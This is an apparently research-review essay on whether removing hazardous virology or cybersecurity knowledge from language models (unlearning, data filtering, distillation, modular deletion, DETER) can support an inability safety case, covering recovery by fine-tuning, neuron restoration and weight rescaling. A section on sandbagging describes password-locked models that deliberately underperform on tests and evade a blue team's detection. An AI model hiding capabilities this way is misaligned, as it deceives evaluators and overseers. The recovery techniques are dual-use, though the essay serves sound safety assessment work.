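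The advice to stop testing at diminishing returns suits an ordinary weak model, because better prompts and tools tend to improve its results gradually. It is less safe after unlearning, because a short round of fine-tuning may restore knowledge that a hundred prompts failed to bring out. Testers of a removal claim should therefore fine-tune the model even if prompting has stopped producing results.

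Filtered models need the same treatment. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* warns that models trained on DNA and protein sequences may retain harmful knowledge in their hidden layers even when developers have filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data, and that common techniques can recover that knowledge.

Even thorough testers may elicit less from a model than a real attacker would. Goemans and colleagues point out that some people who find better elicitation methods have reasons to keep them private, and that a state may own data no evaluator can use, such as a secret collection of software vulnerabilities. They propose a conservative threshold, low enough that a moderate improvement in the attacker's methods would not make the model dangerous. This links premises 3 and 6, because the less an assessor trusts the elicitation, the wider the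 margin has to be.

### Sandbagging

Goemans and colleagues define sandbagging as deliberate underperformance for a strategic purpose, such as avoiding shutdown, and consider it less relevant to a safety case that deals only with misuse. It matters more for removal claims, because a model can underperform in the same way without any strategy. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, note that a developer could instil sandbagging by mistake if it tries and fails to remove a dangerous capability with a shallow unlearning technique.

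Taylor and colleagues tested whether evaluators could detect hidden capabilities by setting a red team against a blue team. The red team prepared five versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. It trained two to sandbag, meaning that they did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password, a model's score had to rise by at least 10 percentage points on one or more tests, which proved that the ability was still there. The other three models performed normally, but the red team gave them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the blue team. The blue team then had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how the red team had trained any of the five.

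In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, simple classifiers used to detect signs of deception in a model's activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three normal ones as sandbagging. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train the models, and it classified two correctly. The sandbagging models were hardest to spot when the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model's answers. An unlearned model that gives plausible wrong answers could be just as hard to tell from one that lacks the knowledge.

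Training worked much better at restoring performance than at detecting sandbagging. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored both sandbagging models to full performance. One answer contains hardly any of the knowledge the other questions require, so most of a large improvement must come from knowledge already in the model. But the same training sometimes improved the normal models too, which is why the blue team still made mistakes.

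The virology assessor has an easier task than the blue team in one respect, because the assessor does not need to know whether or why the model is sandbagging. Premise 3 is false whenever so little training brings the knowledge back. To compare the treated model with one that never had the knowledge, the assessor needs only one or a few correct answers to train both on. If only the treated model improves greatly, the knowledge was hidden.

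Such a test has to use correct answers to the hazardous questions themselves. Taylor and colleagues found that neither fine-tuning on tasks where the models were not underperforming nor training them to stop refusing removed the sandbagging. Fine-tuning the virology model on ordinary biology might therefore reveal nothing. To run the test, the developer must let a few trusted people handle sensitive material.

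Taylor and colleagues caution that their password-locked models may be easier to restore with training than models that underperform for other reasons, so a model that does not improve after training may still hold the knowledge. They studied only ten models, with one blue team, and used tests with clear right answers.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI made roughly this argument when it released the gpt-oss models in August 2025. It had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half, but it did not present this as proof of safety. Instead, it argued that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, would stay below the "High" risk threshold even if a capable adversary trained it for harm. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for severe risks, a model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help towards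 creating a known biological threat.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an adversary with machine learning expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained two specialised versions, one to answer biology questions with a web browser and expert data, and the other on 264 capture-the-flag challenges.

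The researchers compared the biology version with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse biology requests, and with three open-weight models that they did not fine-tune, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They compared the cybersecurity version with the ordinary o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High in both fields.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It did well on written questions but was worse than the human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, it scored about the same as o3 on average and about three to five points above DeepSeek's model with browsing. The extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. All versions scored below o3 on the capture-the-flag tests, and no model completed any of the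 larger simulated network attacks without hints. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

This is much better evidence for premise 3 than a test of the released model would have been. OpenAI used its own training methods, which few attackers could match, and three external reviewers assessed the plan. According to the model card, they made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent.

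One of those reviewers, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2025), made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent, and judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six. In the remaining one, which concerned premise 6, METR asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later said it had internal thresholds for biology, fixed in advance, but did not share them. METR also reported that o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the classification seemed to depend heavily on the fourth, a test of errors in protocols. Outsiders could not tell how far below the threshold gpt-oss was.

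METR's review also had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, OpenAI had to approve the published account, and recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days. OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the model was wise or whether its thresholds were valid.

Premise 4 also has a gap. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pretraining, for example on the documents the filter removed, might increase the model's capabilities more than their method did. That experiment would have directly tested how easily someone could supply the missing knowledge. METR adds that the threat model leaves out better-funded groups, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

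It is also unclear whether removing biology data had any effect. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two performed about equally. Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering. That may be too strong, because the comparison mainly concerns halving the biology datasets, and a model may learn nearly as much from half the data. Wallace and colleagues suggest a more hopeful reading, that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. A developer could not use either reading to claim that the knowledge was gone.

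OpenAI's second reason for the release was that gpt-oss would add little risk because other open models were about as capable. It added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking to the comparison when they came out partway through the work. A model can be dangerous and still add little risk if similar models are already available, so this reason does not support a claim of inability. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level.

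In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues reported that every model they had evaluated was meaningfully below High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated Astra as Critical in that field, the first of the company's models to reach this level. OpenAI could not use the 2025 argument for a model like Astra, because the argument requires the capability to be low even after adversarial training. Astra's weights are not public, and its designation does not show that gpt-oss has become dangerous. But it does bear on premise 5 for gpt-oss, since attackers may now be able to get training data from much stronger models. How much this would help them is uncertain. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, its cybersecurity results did not improve.

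### How far below the threshold is far enough?

The AI Security Institute says that confidence in an inability argument should fall as test results approach the danger threshold, because the tests may not capture the capability that matters, the threshold may be in the wrong place, and there may be other unknown facts about the system, including sandbagging. These problems also exist for weak models, but they rarely change the conclusion. An error of a few points in the test or the threshold makes no difference if a model can hardly answer a question about viruses, but it could mean that a model near the threshold is already dangerous.

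A simple inequality shows what premise 6 requires. Let S be the best score that testers got from the model and T the danger threshold. Let e be the number of points that the testers may have missed through weak elicitation or sandbagging, and t the number of points by which the threshold may be too high. The results support the claim only if

S + e < T − t

or, put differently, if the gap T − S is larger than e + t. Take an invented threshold of 60 points, with e = 10 and t = 5. The gap must then exceed 15 points. A model that scores 30 passes easily. A model that scores 50 does not, although it is below the threshold.

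Removal makes e hard to estimate. Suppose the virology model scored 75 before unlearning and scores 27 now, close to what guessing would give. If unlearning only hid the knowledge, the testers may have missed as many as 48 points, which is more than the gap of 33, and the true figure could still be 75. An ordinary weak model has no earlier high score to return to. A developer also has little reason to remove knowledge unless it suspects that the untreated model is near or above the threshold, so removal claims will tend to concern the more capable systems for which the institute considers inability arguments less reliable.

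The developer should therefore measure the margin from the highest score that anyone reached in a recovery test. If skilled testers fine-tuned the virology model with a larger budget than the attacker's and got it only to 35, adding the 10-point allowance would give 45, which is below the adjusted threshold of 55, so premise 6 would hold. If they got it to 50, the total would be 60 and the claim would fail, no matter how close to guessing the model had scored before fine-tuning. A developer that filtered its data from the start has no earlier score to show how much knowledge could come back, so it would have to estimate one from a similar unfiltered model, much as Wallace and colleagues did with o4-mini.

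## Does the method of removal change how far the claim can be trusted?

The margin in a removal claim depends on how far testers can push the model's score back up, which varies greatly with how the developer removed the knowledge. A model that had virology knowledge unlearned after training and one trained on data filtered to exclude it might both score 27 on the virology test, but in most published experiments the unlearned model regains its old ability with much less training than the filtered model needs to reach the same level. These experiments used models far smaller than the largest commercial ones, and none of the methods made recovery impossible.

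### Unlearning a finished model

Relearning alone does not prove that a model had kept the knowledge, because the fine-tuning may have taught it again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied an unlearning method to a set of facts, fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it only on the rest, which could not be worked out from the ones it was taught. One dataset, for instance, pairs 20th-century events with their dates. Knowing the year of one event does not help with the year of an unrelated one, so a model that gets many of the untaught years right must have kept them in its weights.

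Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training the model to predict the unwanted text badly and ordinary text well, and training it on wrong answers. Fine-tuning brought back 88 percent of the accuracy that the models had before unlearning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the work, explains that the methods received the facts as plain text while the tests used multiple-choice questions, so a method could not succeed just by making the model bad at the test's format.

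Deeb and Roger first had to teach the models the facts in one of the four datasets. They caution that unlearning can look more robust when tested on recently taught facts than it is for knowledge from the original training. The virology developer's model learned its virology in the original training, so an assessor should discount any evidence that comes only from recently taught facts.

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) also recovered most of the capabilities that unlearning had supposedly removed. In one case, fine-tuning an RMU model on 10 examples unrelated to the hazard was enough, which is strong evidence that RMU had left the knowledge in place.

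Both studies date from 2024, and some newer methods do better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the weakness of the older ones. A network's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Common unlearning methods mostly change the activations along the few large directions, and fine-tuning easily reverses those changes, often by more than 90 percent. Xiao and colleagues approximate the speed of the reversal as

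R ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

where R is the share of the change along one direction that fine-tuning has undone after T steps, σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, and c is a constant. If one direction has a hundred times the variance of another, fine-tuning reaches the same R along it in a hundredth of the steps. The formula comes from a simplified, linear model of training. Their own method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), leaves the large directions out when it computes the unlearning loss, so that the changes fall mainly on directions that recover slowly.

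Xiao and colleagues ran Deeb and Roger's test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned the model on 80 percent of the facts and tested it on the other 20 percent. The table gives their results on WMDP's cybersecurity questions. MLP Breaking is an unlearning method that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original direction. CIR is an earlier technique that removes the large directions from each training update.

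| Unlearning method | Score before fine-tuning (%) | Score after fine-tuning (%) | General knowledge, MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.6 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 52.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 49.3 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 50.5 | 64.1 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 61.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 65.0 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 64.7 |

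Before fine-tuning, every unlearned model scores between 20 and 29 percent, close to guessing. Afterwards, the scores range from 32 to 56 percent. MLP Breaking looks slightly better than RMU before fine-tuning and slightly worse afterwards, so an assessor can learn very little from the ordinary test score about which model would resist an attacker.

If an assessor knows only that a developer used unlearning, the safest assumption is that modest fine-tuning will restore most of the knowledge. A result like the one in the bottom row would deserve more credit, but that result comes from the team that invented the method and covers one model and one kind of attack. MCU also made little difference on its own. The large gains appeared when the team combined CIR with MLP Breaking, and adding MCU then increased them.

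### How unlearned models hide answers

Fine-tuning shows from the outside that knowledge has survived. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, written as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for that knowledge inside the network. They concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

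Shone and Dunlap examined 23 public models that other people had already unlearned, using 1,987 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions. Evaluators usually score such a test by whether the model picks the right letter from A to D. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions the original model had got right. Some models did little better than guessing when they had to choose a letter.

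The methods seem to hide answers in two ways. Those that do best on the usual test work like a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in this case text about cybersecurity. The news site Infobae reports that certain neurons (units that each add a fixed contribution to the network's calculation when active) respond 20 to 100 times more strongly to such text than before unlearning. They still respond weakly to other text. The extra activity disrupts the calculation of the answer but doesn't erase the knowledge that the calculation uses.

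Other methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to predict the unwanted text badly), seem to let the model compute the answer in its middle layers and then block it near the final layer. These methods also make the model worse at ordinary text.

Shone and Dunlap tested these explanations by reversing the changes. A model of the kind they studied has about 460,000 neurons, according to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). In several models, they restored a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the hidden answers ranked first again. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

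In models treated with two of the methods, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the activations along a direction that could be identified. Removing that single direction raised the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. This fits the design of CUT, which works by shifting the activations, so much of the original calculation is still there once the shift is removed.

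Current unlearning tests may encourage such triggers. An unlearning method trains on a collection of cybersecurity texts and is then tested on facts that those texts may not contain. Deleting individual facts would not lower the score on facts the method never saw, but a trigger that responds to the whole topic would. Infobae reports that the researchers think a method that truly deleted information might do badly on current tests for this reason. They suggest separating hazardous information from the rest during training.

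The study did not measure whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack, as Infobae points out. Ranking the right answer first out of four is much easier than producing it unprompted or using it. An assessor also cannot conclude that the other nine models had lost the knowledge, because they may retain it in a way that this test does not detect. The result does suggest an easy first check for an assessor of the virology model, who can score the test by answer text as well as by letter. If the correct answers still rank first, premise 3 (that the model lacks the knowledge) fails, and no one has to fine-tune the model to show this.

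Users of an online service usually cannot fine-tune the model or inspect its neurons, so the main concern with them is prompting. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, describes a controlled study at Microsoft Research in which models that passed standard tests of forgetting did much worse once researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reports recovery in up to 84.3 percent of tests. That figure is a maximum, so it does not show what a typical user would achieve. Still, the virology developer cannot assume unlearning holds against people who only type questions, and needs evidence from testers who rephrased the questions and kept trying.

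### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

A developer can try to leave the hidden knowledge behind by distilling the unlearned model into a new one with random starting weights. Lee and his collaborators found that the copy resists relearning even though the model it was distilled from does not.

Distilling a whole model into one with random starting weights takes a lot of computing power. A variant that needs less adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage through distillation. More noise makes the result more robust but takes more computing power. At its strongest, this variant matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80 percent of the computing power. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data, a major advantage where hazardous documents are hard to find.

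Shone and Dunlap's findings suggest a possible weakness in distillation, which usually trains the new model on the old model's probabilities, not just its final choices. If an unlearned model still gives correct answers the highest probability, a copy might pick up some of that knowledge, at least where the distillation texts touch on the hazardous topic. Lee's results show that this need not happen, but they come from small research models. The virology developer should therefore run the text-based check before distilling and a recovery test on the new model afterwards. If neither finds a problem, the assessor can treat the new model much like a filtered one.

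### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The best evidence for filtering comes from *Deep Ignorance* (2026), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use hazardous information in the prompt.

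This supports premise 4 (that the actor cannot restore or supply the knowledge) for attackers with up to about that much text and training. It may not apply to another developer's filter, because filters differ greatly in what they catch.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a much weaker result at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They used a classifier to find harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. This reduced the models' lead over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 percent, while useful abilities survived. If an unfiltered model scored 55 percent on a four-choice test, a reduction of that size would bring the score to 45 percent, still 20 points above chance. A developer who reported only that it had filtered its data would omit the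 most important fact, which is how much the filtering reduced the harmful capability.

Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents may lose less useful material for the same reduction in risk. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that this works at scale even when some of the labels are wrong. A developer of a virology model could then keep most of a biology paper and remove only its hazardous passages. The assessor would still need to know how many hazardous passages got through the filter.

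### Does missing knowledge guarantee slow recovery?

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) argues that a model released without any knowledge of virology may still learn it quickly. Removing knowledge changes what a model knows at release, but not how quickly it learns, which is a separate property.

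A toy model based on one of their examples makes the point. It has two weights, a and b, and multiplies its input x by both, so its output is a · b · x. The input is always 1 or −1, and the correct output is the input itself, which the model produces when a · b = 1. The error to minimise is ½(ab − 1)². With a step size of 1, each training update changes the weights as follows:

a → a + (1 − ab) · b

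b → b + (1 − ab) · a

Suppose one developer releases the model with a = 0 and b = 1, and another with a = 0 and b = 0. Both versions output zero for every input, so neither reveals anything about the right answer. But a single update moves the first version to a = 1 and b = 1, and it then answers perfectly. Updates never change the second version, because the change to each weight is zero. An attacker could get around that by adjusting the weights slightly by hand, so the second version isn't secure either. Nobody could have predicted the difference between the versions from their outputs, which were identical.

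Rosati and colleagues state the result in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. They consider what the weights reveal about a randomly drawn set of harmful documents, and what the model's internal representation reveals about the correct answers. A model with zero information can recover in a single update, so a guarantee that covers every such model cannot set the minimum above one update, which makes it worthless.

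Conversely, a model can keep information while hardly showing it. Rosati and colleagues describe a case where a model trains on one harmful example and then on many safe ones. Each safe update shrinks the effect of the harmful example by the same factor. With a step size of 0.1, fifty safe updates leave about half a percent of the effect, yet anyone who can read the weight can still tell the answer from its sign. In their experiments on Pythia-160M, a small language model, recovery tended to be faster when the model had seen the target material later in training. This suggests that hazardous documents a filter misses may do more damage if they appear near the end of training.

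#### The challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

Rosati and colleagues then tested the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rescaled some of the weights so that the changes cancel out, which leaves the model's outputs exactly the same but changes how it responds to training. The rescaling needs no extra data or training. They fine-tuned four versions on WMDP biosecurity questions and tested them on 100 held-out questions.

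| Version of the model | Accuracy on the training questions (%) | Accuracy on the 100 other questions (%) | Median updates to reach 60% on the training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original weights | 68.9 | 60.0 | 125 |
| Filtered, original weights | 58.5 | 45.3 | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3 | 54.0 | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 | 225 |

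With its original weights, the filtered model learns more slowly than the unfiltered one, as *Deep Ignorance* suggests it would. Rescaling the weights closes the gap on the training questions. It can also make the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though nobody has removed anything from it. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the earlier results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning they depend on how the weights happen to represent the model.

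That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. On questions the models had not trained on, the rescaled filtered model still trails the unfiltered one by six points. The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered model to learn faster but did not do the same for the unfiltered one. An attacker would speed up learning in whichever model they had, so a fair comparison would use the fastest-learning version of each. If the unfiltered model also learned faster after rescaling, filtering might keep its advantage.

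The experiment was also small. Each version had three runs of 293 updates, with four questions per update, and the runs differed only in the order of the training questions. O'Brien and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 steps. The test had only 100 questions, so a gap of a few points is a difference of a few answers, and the results for the slowed unfiltered model and the unaltered filtered one (42.7 and 45.3) are too close to separate. Rosati and colleagues also used a single learning rate (the size of each training step) and the simplest form of gradient descent, and they note that other training methods need their own analysis.

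In discussing the results, they say more carefully that they have found a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering or unlearning. This claim is well supported because it rests on mathematical examples rather than on the 100 questions. The virology developer cannot argue that its model will be slow to learn virology just because the model has no virology knowledge now. It has to show this by attacking the model, which is why premises 3 and 4 need separate evidence.

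#### What testers should change

Testers should not assume that the first recovery speed they measure is the fastest an attacker can achieve. In another experiment on Pythia-160M, Rosati and colleagues released the same information-free model at different internal scales. At full scale it typically recovered after one update, at a fiftieth of that scale it took about 300, and at smaller scales it did not recover within 500. But an attacker who raises the learning rate to match gets the fast recovery back every time, so a developer could report a long delay that disappears once someone adjusts that one setting.

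Rescaling can also change the result of comparing a treated model with one that never had the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues taught a tiny language model, BERT-Tiny, to recognise certain kinds of news story, then trained it to lose that ability. The treated model took about 252 updates to recover the ability, while a model that had never learned the task needed only about 75. That gap alone would suggest very successful removal, but in the one run where they rescaled the treated model, its recovery time fell from 280 updates to 25. The untreated model was also much worse at the tasks the developer wanted to keep, so the two were not a close match.

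Testers should therefore try several learning rates and low-compute changes to the weights on both the treated virology model and its comparison model. The lowest effort that succeeds on the treated model is the best estimate of U, the effort needed to undo the removal.

The experiment on *Deep Ignorance* also shows why such a comparison model is necessary. After training on fewer than 1,200 questions, the filtered models scored between 45 and 54 percent on questions they had not seen, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Some of the difference may come from documents the filter missed, but some may come from related biology or from patterns in how people write such questions. A rise on unseen questions does not prove that a model had hidden knowledge unless testers choose facts that are independent of each other, as Deeb and Roger did.

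### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Shilov and colleagues' method, selective gradient masking, confines hazardous knowledge to a reserved set of weights. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. Anthropic's *selective gradient masking* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that restoring the removed capability took seven times as much retraining as after conventional unlearning. It also reports that the method was better than filtering at removing unwanted knowledge while keeping useful abilities, particularly when some labels were wrong.

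Anthropic describes a broader set of tests for GRAM, the modular design of Roland and colleagues. In a small trial on children's stories, the researchers could remove any chosen topic from the model, and each version performed almost identically to a model trained from scratch without that topic. They then trained a larger model on web text, code and scientific papers, with separate modules for its four dual-use fields. Deleting a module removed the capability about as well as filtering that material out of the training data, and did not harm general performance. Restoring the knowledge by training on a small amount of data from the removed field was about as hard as it was after filtering.

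The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM matched filtering at every size, and the difference between having a module and not having it grew with model size. Getting round the protection also took relatively more resources in larger models. These results are encouraging for the virology developer, but its model may be many times larger than the largest one tested.

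The researchers scored GRAM by how well the model predicts the next token, not by what it can do. A model that predicts virology papers badly probably knows less virology, but it might still help a novice with a particular step. Anthropic also acknowledges that some dangerous capabilities may be too bound up with general knowledge for any method to separate, a problem that filtering shares. For example, a virology module could hold the facts about particular viruses while the main network kept the laboratory skills that an attacker needs. An assessor can therefore give GRAM about the same credit as filtering for resistance to fine-tuning, but only after the developer has tested the model without its module on tasks that resemble the harm. The objection by Rosati and colleagues also applies to GRAM, because deleting a module does not guarantee that the remaining network learns slowly.

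### Training against the removed documents

Filtering alone discards hazardous documents, whereas *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filters them out of the training data and then uses some of them to suppress what the model learns. At regular intervals during training, it takes a step that makes the model worse at predicting the removed documents. Between these steps, the model continues to learn from the remaining data.

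Glarou and Jaggi trained four models from scratch, with between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. The filter removed the most medical 20 percent of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step against documents from the most medical 5 percent. To measure resistance, they fine-tuned each model on biomedical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did.

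The DETER model needed about three times as much text to catch up as a model with filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and about 20 times as much at 1.03 billion. Applying RMU to the filtered model after training helped much less, multiplying the text needed by 1.3 to 1.5 at every size. Filtering by token multiplied it by about 2.2 for the largest model.

The amounts of text were tiny, however. The largest filtered model caught up after 0.10 million tokens, about one novel's worth. The DETER model took 2.09 million, which is about twenty novels, or around 0.01 percent of its original training text. An attacker who can fine-tune a model could probably find that much. Filtering alone became no harder to undo as the models grew, since the smallest filtered model had needed 0.13 million tokens.

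The results on medical questions were less clear than those on PubMed text. Glarou and Jaggi kept training the two largest models well past the point where they caught up. The DETER models remained worse at medicine than the models with filtering alone, but ended up matching the models with token filtering. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the field closest to medicine.

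One of their side experiments shows how misleading a score taken before fine-tuning can be. An optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, keeps a running record of past updates. When ordinary training and the steps against medicine shared one record, the smallest model's loss (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 10.99 on PubMed papers, compared with 0.47 when the records were separate. Yet both versions took about the same amount of fine-tuning to undo, around 1.6 times as much as filtering alone took. Nearly all the additional damage disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning. An assessor who looked only at the score before fine-tuning would have given far more credit to the version with the shared record, even though it was no harder to attack and had done much more damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

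Glarou and Jaggi used the learning rate and schedule that worked best against each model, which answers part of the objection by Rosati and colleagues. But they did not try every way of modifying the weights, trained each model only once, and do not claim that the trend will hold for larger models or truly hazardous knowledge.

DETER also means that the virology developer can no longer claim, as it could with filtering alone, that the model never trained on the documents its filter caught. The model has trained on some of them, although only to get worse at predicting them, and its weights depend on what they contain. The developer would need to show that nobody can reverse this training to recover the contents. Filter errors also do more harm, because the model may train against useful biology as well as missing the chance to learn it.

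### The routes compared

Figures for different removal methods are hard to compare across studies because the studies measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on text about biological threats and tested for hazardous knowledge, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how soon a model could predict medical papers. This may explain why filtering appeared to withstand 300 million tokens of further training in one study and only 0.10 million in the other. A model can get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its vocabulary and style without learning many facts. An assessor should therefore compare methods mainly within a single study. O'Brien and colleagues and the GRAM researchers both found filtering much harder to undo than unlearning, so that ranking is more reliable than any particular number.

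For the virology developer, unlearning alone deserves little credit as protection against anyone who can fine-tune the model, unless skilled testers have tried and failed to restore the knowledge. Filtering and confinement deserve more credit, but only up to the amount of training that testers have tried.

| Route | Strongest support | Strongest counter-evidence | Scale tested |
|---|---|---|---|
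| Unlearning a finished model | The best method of Xiao and colleagues rose only from 25.9 to 31.6 percent after fine-tuning, against 57.6 for the original model | Deeb and Roger recovered 88 percent of the original accuracy; Shone and Dunlap found correct answers still ranked first in 14 of 23 models | 8 billion parameters for Xiao and colleagues |
| Unlearning, then distilling into a fresh model | Lee and his collaborators matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data at lower cost | No direct failure, but the unlearned model's probabilities may pass on hidden knowledge | Small research models |
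| Data filtering | O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning | Rosati and colleagues closed the gap on training questions by rescaling the weights; the filter of Chen and colleagues removed only a third of the model's lead over guessing | 6.9 billion parameters for O'Brien and colleagues and for Rosati and colleagues |
| Confinement and deletion | GRAM matched filtering at all seven sizes, according to Anthropic | Scores cover only next-token prediction, and some capabilities may be inseparable from general knowledge | 50 million to 5 billion parameters for GRAM; 254 million for selective gradient masking |
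| Filtering plus training against the removed documents | Glarou and Jaggi needed 20 times as much fine-tuning text as for filtering alone | The largest model still caught up after 2.09 million tokens | 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters |

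## Could the harm still happen if the knowledge were gone?

Even if the virology developer shows that its model lacks K, the hazardous virology knowledge, it still has to show that the model cannot help a novice make a dangerous virus. The user might give the model the knowledge, or the model might work it out. The novice may need a different kind of help. The developer may also have left part of the hazard in place because legitimate users need the same knowledge.

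### Knowledge from the prompt or a search

Language models can use information they read in a prompt without any further training, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this ability defeats removal as a way of controlling what a model does. By "ununlearning" they mean using the prompt to give a model knowledge that it has lost or never had. If M is the original model, M′ the model after removal and x a question about the removed material, their claim is roughly

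M(x) ≈ M′(context + x)

With the right context in front of it, the treated model answers about as well as the original.

Shumailov and colleagues give the example of a model that understands animals through six features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, and a tiger is a big, striped cat. A zebra is big and striped, and it gallops. Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still knows what "big" and "striped" mean, because it needs both to understand zebras. A user can therefore describe a big, striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. The same would happen with a model that had never read about tigers, so a better removal method would not help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter the model's inputs and outputs. They expect these filters to be imperfect too,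 since the harm in a request can depend on its context.

The argument is conceptual and isn't tested by experiments. It also assumes that the user can describe what is missing. Anyone who can define a tiger as a big, striped cat already has the knowledge that the developer removed, but a novice who has never heard of a laboratory technique cannot define it in a prompt and would need a document that describes it.

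O'Brien and colleagues tested that situation on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers from the hazardous texts that accompany WMDP and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Each model answered the questions "closed-book", from memory, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well open-book.

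The researchers then added circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted giving the right answer even when the abstract contained it. However, no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book questions, so circuit breaking does not solve the problem for a model with public weights. It may also make the model less useful to legitimate users, since a model that cannot process a virology abstract presumably cannot summarise one for a vaccine researcher.

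The open-book result refutes any claim that a filtered model cannot give correct answers about the hazard, but it is much weaker evidence about uplift. A non-expert could have answered the same questions by reading the abstract, so a high score demonstrates reading comprehension but doesn't show whether the model can turn a paper into a working procedure.

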